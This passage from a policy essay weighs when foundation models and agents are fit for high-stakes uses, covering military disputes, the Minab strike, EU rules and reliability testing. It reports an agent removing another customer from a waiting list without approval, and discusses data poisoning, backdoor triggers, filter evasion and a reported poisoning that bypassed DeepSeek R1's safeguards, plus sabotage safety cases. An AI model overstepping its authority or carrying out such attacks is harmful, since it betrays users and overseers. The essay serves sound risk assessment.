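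This plan has no test for when to move from one phase to the next. The agencies admit that current evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. An organisation could run an agent for a year without trouble and still not know whether it was ready for more access or just hadn't been attacked yet.

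### The military dispute

Khlaaf and colleagues object more to where a model comes from than to any particular task. They think armed forces may need to keep their own systems separate from commercial foundation models because those models lack traceability. They are mainly concerned with intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets. Commercial models also learn from civilians' personal data, they add, which an enemy could extract and use to find people. They also cite simulated conflicts in which off-the-shelf models often escalated.

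To show that the armed forces share this worry, the paper quotes the US Navy's view that commercial models are "not recommended for operational use cases". The full sentence in the Navy's September 2023 memo, as reported by Federal News Network, advises against such use only "until security control requirements have been fully investigated, identified and approved". One of the Navy's main concerns was confidentiality, because language models save every prompt and a sailor who typed in sensitive plans might be disclosing them to outsiders. The memo also required people to check the models' output for errors.

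The guidance was still in force in January 2025, when the Navy cited it in a warning to sailors about the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The policy had changed greatly a year later, when a memo of 28 January 2026 required all Navy organisations to move their generative AI work to GenAI.mil by 30 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (2026). This Pentagon platform offers commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Staff may enter controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret), but not health records or personal data.

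Clearing a platform to hold sensitive information addresses the concern about leaks. It doesn't show what the models were trained on or who scored their answers, so the traceability objection is as strong as before. The Pentagon has accepted the traceability risk but hasn't answered the objection.

Defense Department leaders argue for using the models mainly because they are useful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency", with examples from drafting letters to analysing drone footage. Small Wars Journal (2026) contrasts this with familiar failures, such as the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes officials at a defence conference in September who use the models, including one who refuses to look at work that staff haven't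 run through AI at least once. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said users of the targeting platform Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

Another, less satisfied official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. This was partly because GenAI.mil offered no agents and couldn't read an inbox. The complaint is a useful measure of how much time security restrictions can add. An agent that reads email is also the standard target for prompt injection, so the restrictions behind at least some of the lost time may have provided protection. None of these officials gave figures on errors or resistance to attack, and their enthusiasm is weak evidence about either.

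In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic refuses two uses of its models, for different reasons. It won't supply its models for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" and proper guardrails don't exist. It also refuses mass surveillance of Americans, which it considers incompatible with democratic values. That objection would remain even if the models were perfectly secure and accurate.

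Amodei supports a wide range of other military work, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and says fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. His exclusion is much narrower than the one Khlaaf and colleagues want. If poisoned data made a model misidentify a building, the error could enter an intelligence report long before any weapon was involved. A person who approved an attack based on that report might have no reason to doubt it.

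The Defense Department insisted on being free to use the software for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that in effect bars defence contractors from doing business with the company. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic over the summer, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Vincent reported for DefenseScoop in October that seventeen former officials had since asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the label was a pretext for punishing the company.

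The "supply-chain risk" dispute that Vincent describes was over contract terms, although the phrase sounds like a finding about tampering. The parties disagreed over whether a supplier may refuse particular uses of its product or whether only the law and the customer may set limits.

### The war in Iran and the Minab strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's statement. Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and the Pentagon has since moved it to other companies' models. Claude's role is much less clear. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude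 had played in the war's most notorious strike.

That strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab on the first day. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

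US officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry into the strike on an Iranian primary school to reporters blamed poor intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), Chinese state television's retelling of the American reports, gives the fullest account of the intelligence failure among the sources used here. The US military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change by 2019. They recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

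Responsibility remains in dispute. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, but also cites David Petraeus, a retired general, who believes a person made the final decision. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

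If the officials' account is right, the record that led to the strike was old rather than forged, so hashes and signatures would not have exposed the problem. The reported causes are failures of reliability and accountability, so the case doesn't support the argument from poisoned data. But it is evidence against assuming that a person's approval is enough to make a high-stakes use safe, because that person may believe the software has checked the facts while its supplier believes the customer has.

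### Permission with conditions in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and permits most high-risk uses under conditions. These uses include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity, AI that triages emergency patients, and AI in some regulated products, such as lifts. Providers must manage risks, choose suitable training data, keep logs and ensure that people can oversee the system.

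Article 15 of the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against people who try to poison the training data, tamper with pretrained components, or craft inputs that make the model fail. Few laws mention data poisoning, and this article requires providers to manage it but does not forbid a use because of it.

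The Act doesn't single out language models, so it would allow one to make safety decisions at a waterworks if the provider met every condition. But the German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies endorsed advice that language models almost certainly shouldn't make such decisions. The two positions are compatible because official advice can be stricter than the law. The Act's accuracy requirement might also exclude these models in practice.

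It is uncertain how much protection the poisoning clause will give. The clause requires measures against poisoning but can't require proof that they worked, because no current test can show that a large language model has no backdoor. The company that sells a high-risk system also may not have trained the model inside it.

These conditions don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as water supply and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act excludes defence entirely, so none of its conditions will apply to military uses, which have the most lethal consequences (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

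### What counts as low stakes

A simpler rule would avoid most of these disputes by allowing foundation models only where a wrong or manipulated output can't cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. The six agencies come close to this when they suggest classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and whether they can be undone. The rule works well for a newsletter that an editor reads before it goes out, but it is harder to apply when the harm falls on someone other than the user.

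In an incident reported in August 2026, an agent completed its user's task partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. But the user may well have thought this task was low-risk. The harm from losing a place on a waiting list might range from a nuisance at a restaurant to a disaster at a hospital.

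The stakes also depend on what the software can access. In the agencies' purchasing scenario, the attacker gets in through a tool that everyone considered low-risk. A program that only suggests newsletter titles becomes high-stakes if someone installs it with access to the payroll.

### How uses drift

An organisation usually assesses a tool before introducing it, but people's reliance on it can grow afterwards. Suppose a hospital adopts a model to draft summaries that doctors will check against the full record. The summaries are good and the doctors are busy, so after a year most no longer open the record. The software hasn't changed, but if a summary omits an allergy, a doctor who would once have caught the omission can now miss it and harm a patient.

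CISA and its partners similarly warn that power station staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. In their fictional example of an assessment, a plant considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that workers might replace a part too early. The tool is probably nearly harmless while engineers keep inspecting the generator. If they stopped because the software had found no fault, a missed failure would become the greater danger.

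Officials' statements about Minab suggest that people's expectations of a tool can drift even when nothing else does. Some staff relied on Maven for a check that its supplier says it never agreed to provide. The agencies' safeguard against drift requires that the agent not move into riskier work by itself. It is harder to notice when people have moved it there. A hospital, for example, could log how often doctors open the original record, and reassess the tool if they do so less often.

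### One model behind many small uses

A regulator or a hospital normally judges one use at a time, but thousands of minor uses may depend on the same model. If 10,000 clinics use AI to draft appointment letters, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a serious failure, such as letters with the wrong dates, then on average one clinic will have a serious failure each day.

If the failures are independent, ten or more clinics would fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If all the clinics share one model and the failures come from a fault in it, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular date, all 10,000 could fail together. With the same average failure rate, that would happen on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Neighbouring clinics can help when a single clinic fails, but not when they have all failed at once.

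Michael says the Pentagon was mistaken to rely on a single model, although his concern was that a supplier might fall behind its competitors. Using several models would also reduce the danger of a shared fault, but by less than one might expect from the number of suppliers, because most developers train on Common Crawl. With a shared model, however, the developer can repair a known fault for everyone at once.

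A single clinic cannot remove this risk by keeping its own use minor. Someone would have to look at the whole market, and neither the guidance on operational technology nor the guidance on agents assigns that job to anyone.

### When refusing is worse

A rule that only ever excludes uses can also do harm, because the work still has to be done somehow. Suppose a hospital's staff overlook an allergy in 20 of every 10,000 records, and overlook only 5 with a model's help. Refusing the model then costs 15 avoidable errors per 10,000 records. Now suppose a successful attack would cause 1,000 omissions before anyone noticed. The hospital should expect fewer errors without the model only if the chance of such an attack, over the time it takes to process 10,000 records, is greater than

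15 / 1,000 = 1.5%

Below that figure, the cautious choice would lead to more missed allergies on average. Nobody knows the true probability, because so few real attacks have been documented. A hospital might also reasonably give more weight to many allergies missed at once than to the same number missed in scattered errors.

Cyber defence is a hard case because refusing to use AI doesn't stop attackers from using it. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents kept to low-risk tasks, but it has also published advice on using them to defend networks, where a bad decision could shut down an important service. It again recommends going slowly and increasing the agents' autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature", in the words of GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

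The agencies ask organisations to compare AI with the alternatives. They suggest that a plant first consider established technology, and that an office consider whether it could drop a tedious process instead of automating it. This is good advice where a safer alternative exists, but the comparison may favour the model when the alternative is an exhausted doctor.

The low-stakes rule therefore works best as a starting point for organisations that know little about their model and have a tolerable alternative. The table lists who excludes or permits each application, and why.

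| Application | Who excludes or limits it | Who permits it | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions by language models in operational technology | Nine agencies (CISA) | The EU AI Act, under conditions | Reliability |
| Predictive models for plant maintenance | Nobody named here | The same nine agencies, with human oversight and a fallback | Reliability and security |
| Agents on sensitive or high-risk tasks | Six agencies, until standards mature (Australian Signals Directorate) | Nobody without conditions | Security, reliability and accountability |
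| Military intelligence and targeting with commercial models | Khlaaf and colleagues | The US Defense Department; Anthropic, for intelligence analysis and planning | Security, with reliability as a further objection |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic, for now (Amodei) | The US Defense Department wants no limit beyond the law | Reliability, and the lack of oversight |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Anthropic | The US Defense Department wants no limit beyond the law | Civil liberties |
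| Sensitive military information in public chatbots | The US Navy (Federal News Network) | Nobody named here; the Navy allows some of it on GenAI.mil | Security |
| Emergency triage and other listed civilian uses | Nobody outright | The EU AI Act, with conditions from December 2027 | Security, reliability and accountability |

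## What evidence would justify a high-stakes use

None of these limits includes an error rate below which it would no longer apply. Engineers who design reactors and aircraft controls have worked with such rates for decades. They start from a stated use, decide how often failure would be tolerable, and write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use. If the use changes, they have to make the argument again.

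*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the practice to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He held that in a democracy, engineers should only calculate the risk, and others should decide whether to accept it.

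### Failure rates for safety systems

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The figures in the table come from *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a University of Edinburgh lecture on the standard, and from a glossary by the software company itemis. A demand is an occasion when the safety system has to act.

| Level | Tolerable failures, for a system that rarely has to act | Tolerable failures, for a system in frequent or continuous use |
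|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

The risk determines the required safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and the regulator will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most 1 in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3.

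According to itemis, the numbers apply only to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start, so the standard also prescribes development practices for each level. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about how reliable a system would be if its developers followed those practices.

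### What clean tests can prove

Testing is the most direct way to check a failure rate. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands, and each demand is independent of the others. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 demands without a failure. That failure rate only just meets SIL 4. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners, they need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

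*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the odds are even that it will run for another 1,000. For even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run that long without failing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

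Systems that act rarely are much easier to test, because testers can run the inputs one after another. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to their one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. They add that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

Checking the outputs is the main cost of testing a foundation model. A hospital could quickly generate 30,000 summaries of patients' records, but a doctor would have to compare each one with the record. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or about three years' work for one doctor. A large hospital group or a regulator could afford that. So testers could measure ordinary reliability for many uses that people call high-stakes, and the main obstacle is that nobody has paid for the work.

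One failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim then takes about 47,000 summaries. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing an assessor needs.

The tests also have to be independent, and tests of a language model may not be. If most of the 30,000 patients have similar, common illnesses, the later summaries add little to the first thousand and may not include any rare combination of drugs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In some cases it describes, a perfect record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures, presumably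 because a long run of identical results can be a sign that the tests repeat one another.

Test results from one site also don't establish that a system will be reliable at another. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must resemble real use, and that the same program can be much less reliable at one site than at another. A summariser that passed its tests in a maternity hospital would need new tests in a cancer clinic.

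### Adding evidence about the design

Engineers seldom rely on tests alone. They may also know that a design is simple, that analysts have checked the code, or that the same team has built similar systems before. Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that such evidence could close the gap for the most demanding targets. If a development method has worked on all of n earlier projects, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it works on the next one is

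(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next system falls short.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the lowest failure rate assessors can justify depends on the system and the evidence. They rejected a common reading of the 1993 paper, that nobody can ever justify a claim better than about 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They also wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. With such tests, assessors have to worry more about whether the testing software detects wrong answers.

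*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a way to combine design evidence with tests. The assessor states only what the design evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. Suppose the design evidence makes her 90% sure that a system fails at most once in a million demands, and she knows nothing about the remaining 10%. Before any tests, she can be only about 89% sure that the system will get through its next 10,000 demands, because in the worst case the remaining 10% is the chance that the system always fails. After 30,000 demands without a failure, the paper's formula raises that figure to about 98%. Without the design evidence, the same tests would give about 75% if she started from the complete ignorance that Littlewood and Strigini describe.

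It is hard to see where the 90% would come from with a foundation model, because analysts can't read its parameters the way they read code. Good records of the training data are probably the nearest equivalent. They could reasonably raise an assessor's confidence, but the survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that they don't establish on their own that a system behaves safely.

Design evidence is much easier to get for the software around the model. If the hospital's program gives the model no way to change a prescription, an engineer can confirm this by reading the program. The strongest assurance case for a system containing a foundation model therefore probably depends very little on the model.

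### Attackers and updates

These calculations assume that demands arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, with a trigger that no ordinary record would contain. The model would pass all 30,000 tests whether or not it had the backdoor, so the chance afterwards is still 1%. With such a backdoor, the failure rate might be zero for ordinary records and close to 100% for records that contain the trigger.

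Testers can hire people to attack the system and count their successes, but the count only shows how often those particular attackers succeed. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to defences that had stopped nearly all standard attacks, and the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. A low success rate is still useful evidence if the hired attackers knew the defence, had plenty of time, and were at least as skilled as the people the owner is worried about, but it doesn't support a failure probability such as 1 in 10,000.

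A safety integrity level doesn't cover attackers either. The third edition of IEC 61508-1, whose ballot closed on 13 November 2026, clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The 61508 Association expects the new edition early in 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), it requires designers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but otherwise leaves malicious action to separate security standards. A company that wants to use a foundation model in a plant will therefore need a security argument as well as a safety level.

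Frequent updates can also prevent a hospital from collecting enough evidence about any one model. Suppose a hospital produces 500 summaries a day and has doctors check them all. It would take 60 days to reach 30,000, but if the supplier replaces the model every 50 days, the count restarts before reaching that total. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even a repair can add a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. A brief retest may miss the new fault. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each appeared only once in every 5,000 years of running.

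The hospital could ask the supplier to keep one version available. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that developers regularly compare the hash of the model they are running with that of the approved one, which would expose an unannounced change. But a hospital that stays on an old version misses the supplier's security fixes. It might be better to keep a large set of records with summaries that doctors have already judged, run each new version on those records before the switch, and have doctors read only the new summaries that differ in substance.

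### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West, who also wrote *Mind the Gap* with Whittaker, argue that AI companies have replaced these methods with weaker ones while keeping the vocabulary. They call this "safety revisionism". A safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, should show that a system meets a target someone else has set for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models instead uses safety cases to set the target. Red-teaming once meant staging an attack to test whether an organisation would notice and respond, but AI companies now use the word for probing a model for harmful answers.

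They make the same complaint about tests of general ability. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, not vehicles in general. Similarly, they see no reason to think that a model's score on puzzles is much evidence of its fitness for choosing military targets. They also find that companies promise a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. In their view, this lets the companies that profit from selling the models decide how many deaths are acceptable.

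A score of 97% on a general benchmark means 3 failures in 100 questions. Even if the questions resembled real demands and nobody was attacking the system, that failure rate would only fall within SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, so the score is not evidence that the system would be safe in a power station.

The contrast with established practice is less sharp than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, at least for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidance that regulators used for airliner software in 1992, which set no numerical target for failures because no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators in effect demanded a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". For decades, passengers have flown on airliners whose software regulators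 approved largely for how it was built. Frontier AI, by comparison, lacks a specific use to argue about and a regulator who can refuse approval.

Researchers also disagree about whether to compare a machine with the people it would replace. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a benchmark for military systems because AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. Littlewood and Strigini supported the comparison for surgery, where human work is known to be error-prone and even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. A fair comparison would include the worst plausible performance as well as the average, because a compromised model could repeat one error on thousands of patients, which a tired surgeon could not do.

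### How frontier developers argue

The safety arguments that developers write for frontier models only partly address whether a particular high-stakes use is justified. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on whether its models might commit sabotage, and another for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both concern what a model might do across all its uses, including work inside Anthropic, which no hospital or power company could assess for itself.

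These reports answer some of the criticism. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the report on Opus 4.6 examines eight ways sabotage might happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or manipulating decisions in a government. For each, Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates how strong they are, which amounts to a hazard analysis. Outsiders have also challenged Anthropic's argument. METR (2025) agreed with the pilot report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Claude Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal.

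The reports don't meet the demand for a number set by someone else, because Anthropic rates the risk itself, in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating in a later report because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It is a good sign that the rating can change, but an outsider can't work out how many more incidents would change it again.

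The evidence about training data is thinner. Both Anthropic reports list data poisoning as a danger, but the danger they describe is that the model itself might corrupt its successors' training data. Much of the pilot report's evidence concerns the finished model, including an audit of its behaviour, monitoring, and trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. One of the four general claims in the 2026 report rests on Anthropic's training process, and METR's recommendations in 2025 included filtering the training data. Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to a passage of the Opus 4.6 report quoted by NDTV.

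A scheme from Sandia and Los Alamos, two American nuclear weapons laboratories, gives the data more weight. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) grade the evidence about an AI system on four levels, separately for each task. For a system to reach the third level for safety and security, its supplier must know the sources of the training data and report them to the user, and testers must have attacked the system. A system must meet every criterion for a level, so one whose supplier keeps the sources secret can't reach the third level however well it does in tests. Steinmetz and colleagues accept lower levels for less serious tasks, since a student with a question about nuclear science needs less assurance than an analyst looking for secret weapons programmes. They don't specify how detailed the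 list of sources must be, so a bare mention of Common Crawl might count.

### Five questions about a proposed use

An organisation can't wait for all these arguments to end before it decides what to do with a model. The evidence in this and earlier sections suggests five questions:

1. How bad would a wrong output be, and could anyone reverse the harm?
2. Does text that strangers can write reach the model?
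3. What can the model do without a person's approval?
4. Can somebody check the output without relying on the model?
5. How well does the alternative work?

The table applies them to three uses: drafting a clinic's appointment letters, suggesting maintenance for a generator, and shutting down a chemical plant in an emergency.

| Question | Appointment letters | Generator maintenance | Emergency shutdown |
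|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | A missed appointment, which a phone call can usually put right | An unnecessary inspection, or a breakdown | Deaths |
| Text from strangers | None, if the model sees only the booking | Possibly, in manuals and contractors' reports | Possibly, and an intruder might falsify sensor readings |
| Action without approval | None, since a clerk sends the letter | None, since an engineer orders the work | All of it, since there may be only seconds |
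| Independent check | Yes, against the booking system | Easy for a warning, harder for a missed fault | None in time |
| Alternative | A fixed template | Inspections on a schedule | A simple automatic cut-off |

The clinic needs little evidence to justify using the model for the letters. If a clerk checks 300 drafts and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, and ordinary software can compare every date and name with the booking system before a letter goes out. That comparison works whether the model erred by accident or because of a backdoor, so the clinic doesn't need to know what data the model was trained on. However, a template already fills in names and dates almost perfectly, so the model is worth using only for letters that need individual wording. A letter that tells a patient to stop taking a drug isn't routine and would need a new assessment.

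Generator maintenance is a harder case because an engineer can investigate a false warning by measuring the vibration or opening the casing, but nobody investigates when the model gives no warning. Suppose a company has 200 generators, of which ten fail each year, and it runs the model for three years without acting on its advice. Even if the model predicts all 30 failures, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is about 3/30, or 10%. That record would justify adding the model's warnings to the inspection schedule, but would be weak grounds for dropping the inspections. If the company keeps the schedule, a poisoned model can waste engineers' time but can't easily hide a fault for longer than the gap between inspections.

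For the emergency shutdown, testing for accidents might not rule the model out, because testers could simulate the 3,000 or more demands without a failure that they need at SIL 3. The bigger problems are that the model would have to act alone, nobody could check it in time, and an attacker who found one bad input could choose when to use it. There is also a very good alternative, an automatic cut-off that closes a valve when the pressure passes a fixed limit. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that even a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, which engineers can analyse completely. A foundation model offers nothing here that would make up for losing the ability to do that analysis, and the nine agencies that advise against letting language models make safety decisions in plants reach the same conclusion.

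The plant could still use a model if the cut-off stays in place and the model cannot disable it. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes an international technical report that covers this arrangement, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that AI controls. Only the cut-off then has to meet the safety level.

A plant might also face a danger that no simple rule detects, such as a slow leak that shows up only as a pattern across hundreds of sensors. A model might then be allowed to start a shutdown but never to prevent one. If it missed the leak, the plant would be no less safe than before. The owner would still have to limit false alarms, because someone who could manipulate the model could stop production whenever they liked, which could cause a blackout if the plant were a power station.

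### The evidence that is missing

A company that wanted to make a stronger case today would lack both an agreed risk target and agreed examples for its engineers to follow. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no legislature or international body has agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and they want elected representatives, courts and the public to help decide. A planned international document with examples of AI in safety systems was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

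Adequate records of training data are also lacking. Banerjee and Aarne say auditors would need the address and date of every web page, the name of the model that wrote each synthetic example, and a log of every filter and change. To check the training itself, auditors would also want copies of the model from each step, but these would take an impractical amount of storage. They couldn't repeat the training and compare the results either, because the same data and code don't reliably produce an identical model.

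Nobody outside the companies knows how much poisoned data their filters catch. Banerjee and Aarne show why catching nearly all of it might not be enough. In their example, an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set. The attacker would have to publish 25,000 documents if the filter catches 99% of them, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Even 250,000 documents would make up only about 0.0003% of a collection of 100 trillion tokens.

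This calculation also shows that a filter can make an attack much more work, because the attacker has to write 250,000 documents and get crawlers to collect them, instead of 250. But it assumes that the attacker hasn't disguised the documents. A useful test would measure the filter's detection rate against people trying to get past it, along with the share of harmless text it discards. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. Publishing the results would give customers their first real figures.

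Incident statistics are missing too, though at least one poisoning attack has been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which let users get past the model's safeguards. The case is evidence that one person can poison a commercial model through the web, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks happen.

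To estimate a rate, someone would have to collect reports from many developers and know how many models they had searched and how thoroughly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a centre where developers and security agencies would share such information, as companies in other industries already do. Until something like it exists, a hospital can only guess whether its risk is above or below a break-even figure like the 1.5% in the earlier example.
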